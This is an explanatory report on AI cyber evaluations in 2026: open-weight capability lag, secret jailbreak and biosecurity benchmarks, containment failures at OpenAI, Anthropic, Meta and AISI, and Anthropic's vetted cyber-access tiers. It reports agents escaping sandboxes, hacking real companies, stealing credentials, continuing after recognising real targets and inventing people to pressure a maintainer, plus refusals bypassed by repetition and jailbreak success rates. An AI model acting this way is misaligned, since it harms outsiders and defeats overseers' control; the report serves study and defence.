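AISI tested models on short tasks and on simulated networks. The 70 tasks ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, and models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from that February. One of the simulated networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the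 network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks have no active defenders.

Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Price would not deter attackers either. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. AISI says its estimate may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

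The same lag in months can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models improve. When they improve slowly, a model five months behind is almost as good as the best. After a sudden improvement, it may find only simple flaws while the best model can break into a well-protected program. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In August, The Decoder reported that AISI and its US counterpart had jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, and its safeguards did not block those tasks.

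### What a delay is worth

Defenders of restriction can accept most of the substitution argument and reply that a delay of several months is still valuable. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers have equivalent models without safeguards. Suppose a closed model can find a new type of software flaw in January and open-weight models can do so in May. If a software company uses the closed model to find these flaws in its products by March and its customers install the fixes by April, attackers with open-weight models are too late to exploit them. If the customers take until the following January, attackers have eight months to do so.

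The delay is therefore most useful when defenders, including small companies, can use the restricted model immediately. If a rule excludes small defenders along with attackers, those defenders get no head start.

Holding back a model for a few months also helps more against newly discovered flaws than against old, neglected ones. Many Artex attacks relied on weak passwords, leaked credentials or missing login checks, which attackers can exploit without the best model. The security company GitGuardian told Help Net Security that about 64% of the valid credentials it had found in public code in 2022 still worked four years later, and a four-month delay will do little for organisations that leave leaked credentials active for that long.

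The other part of the reply is about skill. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model has to find or rent computers to run it, connect it to other software and notice when it is wrong. The failed cryptocurrency campaign shows that an attacker can still fail by missing the model's mistakes. But frameworks such as Artex already do much of the connecting, and hosted versions of open-weight models remove most of the need to find or rent computers. The remaining obstacles probably stop beginners more often than organised groups. In the China-linked campaign against more than 200 organisations, CrowdStrike found a human operator steering the agents at key decisions. A group with operators like that can probably manage without a closed model.

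## Safety benchmarks that keep part of their material secret

Nobody could withdraw Artex once others had copied it. The owner of a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models, can avoid that problem by never publishing the sensitive part, but then outsiders have to trust results they cannot fully check. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026 but keeps the attacks secret. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are also secret. BioDisclose, which tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, has a sanitised public part and a restricted part.

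### What the MLCommons benchmark measures

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models answer safely with and without one. A model first receives a plainly worded harmful request, called a *seed*, and then the same request rewritten as a jailbreak. The *resilience gap* is the difference between the two rates of safe answers. A model that answers 95% of seeds safely but only 80% of jailbreaks has a gap of 15 percentage points.

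The seeds come from about 12,000 public practice prompts for AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. MLCommons ran these prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. It preferred those that most models had answered safely, since an attack can only break a safeguard that normally works. Two reviewers then picked 24 seeds for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in all.

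MLCommons took all 12 of its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It tried different settings for them on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. It later left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the automated judge.

Secrecy also influenced the choice of models. All eight are open-weight, partly because MLCommons would have to send the prompts to a closed model's developer and would then have less control over who keeps them. Another reason is that terms of service may forbid such attacks. MLCommons picked the models by number of downloads, with at most one per vendor in each of two size classes.

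Jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The average gap for the three smaller models was about 21 points. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These three may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misjudged their answers. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell which.

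Unsafe answers increased most for the requests that models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about weapons of mass harm from 3.65% to 17.85%. Role-play and template attacks worked best, with an average success rate of 35.7%, while encoding tricks and small changes to the text succeeded less than 15% of the time.

The automated judge makes many mistakes. MLCommons checked it against 859 answers labelled by people, most of them by a single reviewer. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The second rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag about 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge, perhaps because fewer were plain refusals, but an outsider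 would need the hidden answers to find out.

MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference model. This is meant to offset part of the judge's error, but false alarms do not cancel out in a ratio. Suppose the reference model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and another model does so 10% of the time. The ratio is 5, so the second model is graded "Poor". If the judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates are 11.8% and 19%. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the grade rises to "Fair".

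### What MLCommons publishes and why

MLCommons publishes an overall grade and resilience gap for each model. It publishes results for each kind of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all the models. It describes its scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but withholds the names of the attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration.

Maple and colleagues list several criteria for deciding what to release, including four properties of the weakness, but give the criteria no weights or thresholds. A harmless invented case shows how the four properties might apply. A bookshop's chatbot has instructions never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, but a tester finds that it names the murderer when asked to write that character a job reference.

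- **Severity** is how bad the consequences could be. Here, a reader loses a surprise, which favours publication.
- **Transferability** is whether the attack works on other systems. The tester tries eight chatbots and it works on six, which favours caution.
- **Scalability** is how easily somebody can repeat the attack. One sentence works for every novel in the shop, and a program could send it thousands of times. This also favours caution.
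- **Patchability** is whether anyone can repair the weakness. A company that hosts a chatbot can add a filter, but nobody can update every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

The tester should probably publish the sentence, perhaps after giving the hosts a few days to add filters, because the harm is trivial even if the trick spreads widely. If the same trick produced instructions for a weapon, the other three criteria would become strong reasons to withhold it. For weapons of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged across all models.

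Publication can also happen in stages. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice and showed preliminary results to its working group and outside experts before releasing the paper. It plans to publish each model's results for every kind of harm except weapons once it can include margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes. Child-safety experts had advised that such results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. However, wrong figures could mislead those organisations.

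### Secrecy against harm and secrecy against training

The job-reference trick is safe to publish, but publication could ruin it as a test question, because developers could train their models to refuse it. Secrecy can therefore protect people from harmful content or prevent developers from training on the test, and the two purposes call for different rules. Content that would help an attacker may have to stay secret indefinitely. If training is the only concern, the benchmark's owner can publish questions once it has replaced them.

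For the MLCommons attacks, the worry that developers will train on them seems stronger than the worry that attackers will use them. The attacks came largely from published sources, and the classification of attack types is public, so an attacker could assemble a similar collection. The hidden files would save the attacker some work, since MLCommons has already found the most effective settings. But a developer who trained on the exact prompts could make the scores meaningless. Developers can already train on the seeds, which come from the public practice set. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from AILuminate's private official set.

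An owner with both public and hidden questions can look for signs of training by comparing scores. Suppose two models each answer 200 public questions and 200 hidden ones of similar difficulty:

| Model | Public score | Hidden score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| B | 84% | 61% | 23 points |

With 200 questions in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points. Model A's small gap suggests that the two sets are about equally hard, so Model B has probably trained on the public questions or close copies of them. Model B's true ability is close to Model A's. With only 20 questions in each set, chance could produce gaps of up to about 28 points, so Model B's result would be weak evidence that it had trained on the public questions. The comparison also fails if the hidden questions have leaked, because both scores would then be too high.

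A model that has learned the public attacks in a safeguard test might fail on 2% of them but on 20% of the hidden ones, so the public score would understate its failure rate on unfamiliar attacks by a factor of ten.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test to measure whether a model can help when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. Virologists often learn how to handle such problems from colleagues. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

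SecureBio collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained in the 2025 version, 221 included an image. SecureBio had left out some material that it judged too hazardous, and researchers use the methods in the test every day for beneficial work. SecureBio therefore probably hides the questions in large part to keep them out of AI training data, though help with these methods could also serve an attacker.

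Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on matched questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. These figures are now out of date. SecureBio cautions that the test does not directly measure how hazardous a model is, and a high score does not show that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work.

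A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, tested 13 models on the 107 text-only questions, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its own model Beam scored 52%, the best model scored 56.4%, and the experts' reference score was 21.1%. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about one time in 32. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025, because SecureBio has changed the questions and Reflection left out the ones with images.

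Reflection scored the answers itself, so it must have had the answer key. A developer with the questions and the key could train on both. Beam tied for third place, which is not suspicious, but a reader cannot rule out such training from the score alone. For each evaluation, SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and it regularly compares models' scores on the shared and unshared tasks. It also adds *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that make leaked questions easier to find.

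Developers can also have SecureBio run the tests for them. In one such case, SecureBio found that an unreleased model outperformed every model it had previously tested on virology. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the organisation licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies. The European Commission will also have access, as SecureBio is to build the virology test into the Commission's assessment framework under a three-year contract. The public can see the scores on a SecureBio dashboard that covers nine model companies.

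### BioDisclose

In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tried to make more of the material public. Their benchmark has 24 scenarios, such as getting round a laboratory's safety controls. Each scenario appears in four forms (role-play, academic writing, historical research and a series of smaller questions), with five wordings of each form, making 480 prompts in total.

A program grades each answer from 0, a refusal, to 3, a complete workable procedure. Grade 2 means the answer contains relevant technical details, even if it began with a refusal. Claude Sonnet 5 reached grade 2 or higher on 9.2% of prompts, GPT-5.6-Sol on 21.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 36.7%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 49.2% and Qwen 3.7 Max on 64%. No model gave a complete procedure on more than 6% of the prompts. The 480 prompts are variations on only 24 scenarios, so the differences between models are less precise than they would be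 with 480 unrelated prompts. Claude's 95% confidence interval is 3.1% to 16.7%.

Zhu and colleagues plan to publish sanitised descriptions of the scenarios, prompt templates with blanks in place of dangerous details, the grading rules, the code and the overall results. They will restrict access to the full prompts and the most dangerous answers. Their automated judge would therefore be public, whereas MLCommons keeps its own secret. Other researchers could look for errors in the judge, but developers could also train models to satisfy it. People agreed with the judge in most cases about whether an answer had reached grade 2, but about 15% of the answers it graded 2 or higher should have been graded lower.

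The benchmark is built around an attacker with enough scientific training to write a plausible technical request. That person could fill in many of the blanks, so removing those details protects less than it seems to. Sanitising the prompts mainly keeps the full versions from people without that knowledge, and it prevents anyone from simply copying them.

### What secrecy costs

One attack in the MLCommons paper used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and that model was also among the eight under test, although MLCommons' own rules forbid this. The prompts may have been unusually effective against that model. MLCommons noticed the error after running the tests, disclosed it and calculated that it did not change the model's grade. Since the names of the attacks are secret, an outsider could hardly have found the error, and readers have to rely on MLCommons to find others like it.

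Answer keys can also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Either the models shared a mistake or the experts had made one, and an outside virologist cannot help determine which without seeing the question.

Academics without access to the hidden material cannot repeat the experiment. A university group could use MLCommons' public classification and scoring rules to build a similar benchmark. But if it got a different resilience gap, it could not tell whether the attacks, the seeds or the judge had caused the difference. With BioDisclose, the group could check the grading code and statistics but not send the same prompts to a new model.

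The main drawback for a startup is that it depends on the benchmark's owner. Suppose a customer asks the makers of a new chatbot for an MLCommons jailbreak grade. The makers can attack the chatbot with a free harness, but only MLCommons can run the hidden prompts. MLCommons has not yet tested closed models, and it chose its first models by popularity, so a new company's product was unlikely to be included, however safe it was.

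### Ways to open secret tests

AILuminate already divides its prompts, more than 24,000 in each supported language, between a public practice set and a private official set. A startup can use the practice prompts to find and repair failures before an official test, but it should not advertise its practice score as a grade, because a developer can train on those prompts. Benchmarks can also replace their questions regularly. Maple and colleagues cite JBDistill, a project that generates new jailbreak prompts for this purpose.

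*Testing as a service* lets an outsider get a score without seeing the questions. SecureBio offers it to developers on the condition that they do not train on any part of its evaluations. When it runs the tests itself, it keeps the solutions and reports only overall scores. It asks some companies to cover the costs and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from its public reports but cannot have unfavourable findings removed. MLCommons plans its own service, Benchmarking as a Service, in the next phase of its project.

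Such a service solves the startup's problem only if the owner accepts small customers at a price they can pay. It also requires trust in the owner's independence. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has supplied leading AI companies with training data and with lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their models' training material. It may therefore test safeguards it helped to design.

*Gated access* gives researchers the restricted files themselves. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety control access to a related collection of biology papers with an online form. Researchers use the papers to test methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Applicants must name their institutions and everyone who will have access, and they may not pass the papers on without permission. Independent researchers can enter "N/A" as their institution. The two organizations tell applicants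 to email if they have not received the papers within 24 hours, so the check is probably light.

The BioDisclose policy is stricter. Applicants should state their purpose, intended use, institution and plan for keeping the data safe, and may receive only the part they need. Access "may be provided" under the policy, so a researcher who meets all the conditions could still be refused.

*Independent review* is the best way to deal with errors in secret material because reviewers can inspect it and publish only their conclusions. MLCommons says that authorised auditors and researchers can examine its full records under controlled conditions. A member of the consortium has already reviewed the attack code, but its membership makes it less independent than an outside reviewer. A more convincing review would have outside experts answer a random sample of the hidden questions before seeing the official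 answers. If they rejected 6 out of 100 official answers, readers would know to give little weight to differences between models that score above 90%.

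## Tests of AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

An error in a test of a hacking agent can harm people outside the test, while an error in a hidden benchmark produces a misleading score. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that AI models had targeted real systems or people during cybersecurity tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the list.

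Much of the danger comes from the choices that make a test strict. To learn what an attacker could do, testers give an agent a permissive model, tell it to break into something and let it keep trying. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tests favour models that persist and look for ways round obstacles. Testers also run these tests many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur.

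OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked the infrastructure around one of these tests and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Strict capability tests leave such protections off, so testers rely on *containment*, the controls that keep an agent's actions inside the test. These controls usually include a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), limits on network connections, and monitoring that can stop a run.

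### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym to learn what they could do and what safeguards they would need. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a *flag*. The models ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The sandbox was meant to keep them off the internet, but they found previously unknown flaws in the software that supported it.

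OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they went looking for more information because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found it.

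The agents discussed tasks on a message board they had improvised, and 198 of those tasks (93%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

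Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed early signs of trouble. One team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's program for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

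OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building more isolated sandboxes. It gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models to help the company improve its defences.

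### Irregular's customers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic uses to measure hacking ability. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had supplied the environment. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

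In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same domain name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it stole. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

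Irregular's other customers had similar cases. OpenAI's account of outside evaluations (2026) describes a model that broke into a real website that shared its fictional target's name. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a setup error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Lieu's website. SecurityWeek identifies the testing company as Irregular. In September, Google confirmed a case involving Irregular.

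Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the scenario with the shared name tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular normally checks that its invented names do not belong to real companies, but this time it missed a little-known domain. It has disabled the evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

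The published accounts do not fully agree. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. Irregular and Anthropic both call the internet access unintentional, but a source told Axios that the environment had internet access for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

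### AISI's 122 runs

AISI compared a new test range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those runs were among Mythos 5's 43, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

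In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

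A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI also had not told the agents to use the open internet only to fetch tools. Better prompts would probably have helped, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. It is also introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable.

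### Should only large organisations run these tests?

These incidents might seem to support the following argument:

1. A strict cyber test needs a capable model with weakened safeguards and a realistic environment.
2. If containment fails, the model can harm outsiders.
3. Reliable containment takes money, specialist staff and constant monitoring.
4. Only large laboratories, government institutes and specialist contractors have these.
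5. Therefore only they should run strict cyber tests.

The first premise holds for tests of how much harm a model could do, but many security tests are less demanding. For example, a startup does not need a permissive model to check whether its shopping chatbot leaks addresses. It is less clear how much realism the stricter tests need. Irregular argues that some scenarios need internet access because real attackers use it, but Anthropic now expects testers to work without internet access by default.

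The second premise is hard to dispute after the summer of 2026. The Claude models got into real companies' systems using only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The third premise fits OpenAI's case better than the others, because few testers could have ruled out flaws that nobody knew about. But a small tester can afford to check for an open connection before each evaluation and to state clearly which systems are in scope. Irregular or its customers could have discovered the open connection with such a check, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

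On the fourth premise, the failures occurred at the organisations that are supposed to have the resources for containment. OpenAI had a suitable monitor and did not use it. Resources are therefore not sufficient for containment, though they may still be necessary. The failures also do not show that small testers would be safer, because large organisations probably run most tests of the strongest unreleased models and could have most of the accidents even if they were the most careful. A fair comparison would need each group's accident rate per run.

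Large organisations also do far more runs. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a laboratory doing 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one incident, and a university group doing 200 would have a 2% chance. However, ten of AISI's 122 runs went wrong, so doing few runs offers little protection if the agent has open internet access and the task is likely to lead to an incident.

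Supporters of restriction can reply that small testers might fail without anybody noticing. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and it found them in July because it had kept its transcripts and had the staff to search them. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. A university group that deleted its logs might never learn that its agent had attacked someone.

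But a leading laboratory and a specialist contractor also missed these failures for about three months, until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. Outsiders also depend on what the tester chooses to publish. The Record reports criticism that Irregular disclosed less than AISI, which named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review. The danger of unseen failures is therefore a better reason to require every tester to keep logs and report incidents than to exclude small testers.

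A rule based on size would have allowed all of these tests, but requiring testers to check for an open internet connection before each evaluation would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular.

### A minimum containment standard

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents and had restarted them by 31 August under new conditions. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices below, which together are close to a minimum standard. The last column estimates what a small tester would need in order to follow them.

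| Practice | What Anthropic asks for | What a small tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandbox with no outside connection except to the model, checked before every evaluation | Suitable software and some skill |
| Escape test | The model first tries to get out of the sandbox, under close human supervision | Staff time and ideally a second sandbox |
| Solvable tasks | Confirmation that each task has a solution | A worked solution for each task |
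| Stated scope | Instructions that name the targets, permitted actions and network limits | Careful writing |
| Live monitoring | A program that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and ends any run that goes out of scope | A well-adjusted monitor and somebody to answer its alerts |

Monitoring is probably the hardest of these for a startup or university. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the attacks an agent is supposed to make, so a tester has to adapt the monitor to each evaluation. The tester also needs to see the model's reasoning, which depends on the access the developer grants.

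Anthropic's practices do not apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, and they cannot bind anyone testing another developer's open-weight model. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a group that downloads one may soon face the same containment problem with no developer to impose conditions.

OpenAI's new monitoring requirement covers its own research. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of outside testing, which was to cover internet access, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. It also promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to work on shared practices. Irregular plans a public white paper on containment, to which OpenAI intends to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists briefs on incident reporting and on security for AI agents on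 its *Publications* page, but both predate the July incidents.

Any standard will need regular revision. AISI admits it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

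A tester can also reduce the harm from a containment failure by limiting what the agent can reach. If an agent needs the internet only to download tools, the tester can put copies of those tools inside the range. If the agent needs a particular website, the tester can allow that site and block the rest.

These limits may produce false negatives, because a model that fails in a sealed range might succeed with internet access. A tester could run the sealed version first and open a connection only if an important question remains. Anthropic decides on such exceptions case by case, considering whether it and the evaluator could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of scope. Network limits can also fail, as OpenAI's did, so even a sealed test needs monitoring.

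### Shared test ranges

A qualified body could host a range for testers who cannot build their own. A startup would submit its agent or tasks, and the host would control the network, watch the run, stop it if necessary and return the logs. The host could spread the cost of monitoring over many users.

A mistake in a shared test range can also affect every developer that uses it. Irregular overlooked a domain name in one scenario, and models from several developers attacked the same real site as a result. But disabling the scenario removed the risk for every customer.

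Irregular hosts an evaluation platform that it says helps "multiple top frontier labs". AISI builds cyber ranges for its own tests, and its talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* discusses why few ranges suit this kind of evaluation. Startups and universities can build cyber tests with AISI's open-source package Inspect Cyber, which encourages users to verify that each task is solvable. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes companion software that runs an agent's actions in isolation. Users of either tool still have to supply the computers, check that the network is sealed and watch the agent while it runs.

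## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: what a tester must prove

Security testers can do little with a sealed test range if the model refuses to attack it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. Security professionals who want fewer blocks must apply for vetted access. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged its two access schemes into an expanded Cyber Verification Program (CVP) with three tiers.

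### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing, the more exclusive of the two schemes, began on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

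In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. It chose those whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few startups or university groups could meet that standard. Yet the same announcement says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

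The original CVP was open to applications, but it had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. In an email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic limits the new member to the uses described in the application and reserves the right to withdraw access.

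Anthropic widened access to Mythos in stages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a finished product such as a patch. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning product first. Since October, all three CVP tiers have included Mythos models. Glasswing members move to the highest tier without a new review for the models they already use.

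### The three tiers

A startup that only wants to check its own source code does not need to apply, because it can still do that with the public models. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for everyone else.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
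| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Proof | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
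| User limit | None by default for an organisation, one for an individual | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An API key is a password that a program uses to connect to the model. A thief who copies a key can use the model until the key expires, so Anthropic wants keys replaced often. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, and programs will have to obtain temporary credentials instead. Members will also need a phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, which a fake login page cannot capture. These controls address the problem Fortra had with leaked copies of Cobalt Strike.

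Applicants mostly vouch for their own controls. The instructions ask an organisation to "attest" that it has them and do not describe an inspection. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. That could be a problem for a small testing firm whose clients forbid it to share their data.

Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and mass data destruction. In the Red Team tier, safeguards still block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

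An applicant can meet the technical requirements and still fail. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several grounds for caution, including whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government.

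### An individual researcher

An independent researcher who finds and reports flaws in other companies' software for rewards needs a paid Claude plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. This work counts as internal use, so it requires no second approval.

Defense Access is the highest tier open to individuals. It lets a researcher check whether a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires the Red Team tier. In practice the two tasks overlap, because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to show that it is real. Anthropic does not say exactly where its safeguards separate them. A researcher who needs to write exploits would have to join or found an organisation.

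It is also unclear whether a beginner can qualify. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Help Net Security both say that researchers need a record of reported vulnerabilities, but the current application instructions list only proof of identity and a description of their work for individuals.

### A startup with no public credentials

The second applicant is a penetration-testing company that registered six months ago and has no public credentials. It can apply for Defense Access immediately, but its main business requires Red Team Access. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must meet four conditions for that tier:

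1. Its business registration is at least one year old.
2. It has public information about its testing services.
3. At least two of its testers hold certifications in offensive security.
4. It can show a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The startup fails the first condition and can't correct that for six months, however good its testers are. Instead of waiting, it could obtain one recognised credential in its own name: membership of an established security body, a testing accreditation, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The CVE credit is probably the quickest to get. The startup could use Defense Access to find and confirm a flaw in open-source software, report it, receive the credit and apply again. Anthropic accepts a new application seven days after a refusal, but meeting the published criteria does not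 guarantee approval.

A CVE credit is better evidence of skill than of honesty. A capable criminal could register a company and report one flaw to gain access, then use that access to exploit other flaws. The effort and the resulting public record should deter some criminals but might not deter a well-funded group.

Even with Red Team Access, the startup would have to apply separately to work for clients. It would be applying to offer a *managed service*, in which its staff use Claude and customers receive only results the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on such applications in about a week. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. This restriction follows from Anthropic's argument about direct access, but it also limits companies that might compete with Anthropic's own scanning product.

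Anthropic has accepted some commercial testers into the CVP. Escape, which sells AI-powered offensive security testing, announced that it had joined under the earlier rules. Its announcement does not show how many similar firms Anthropic turned down.

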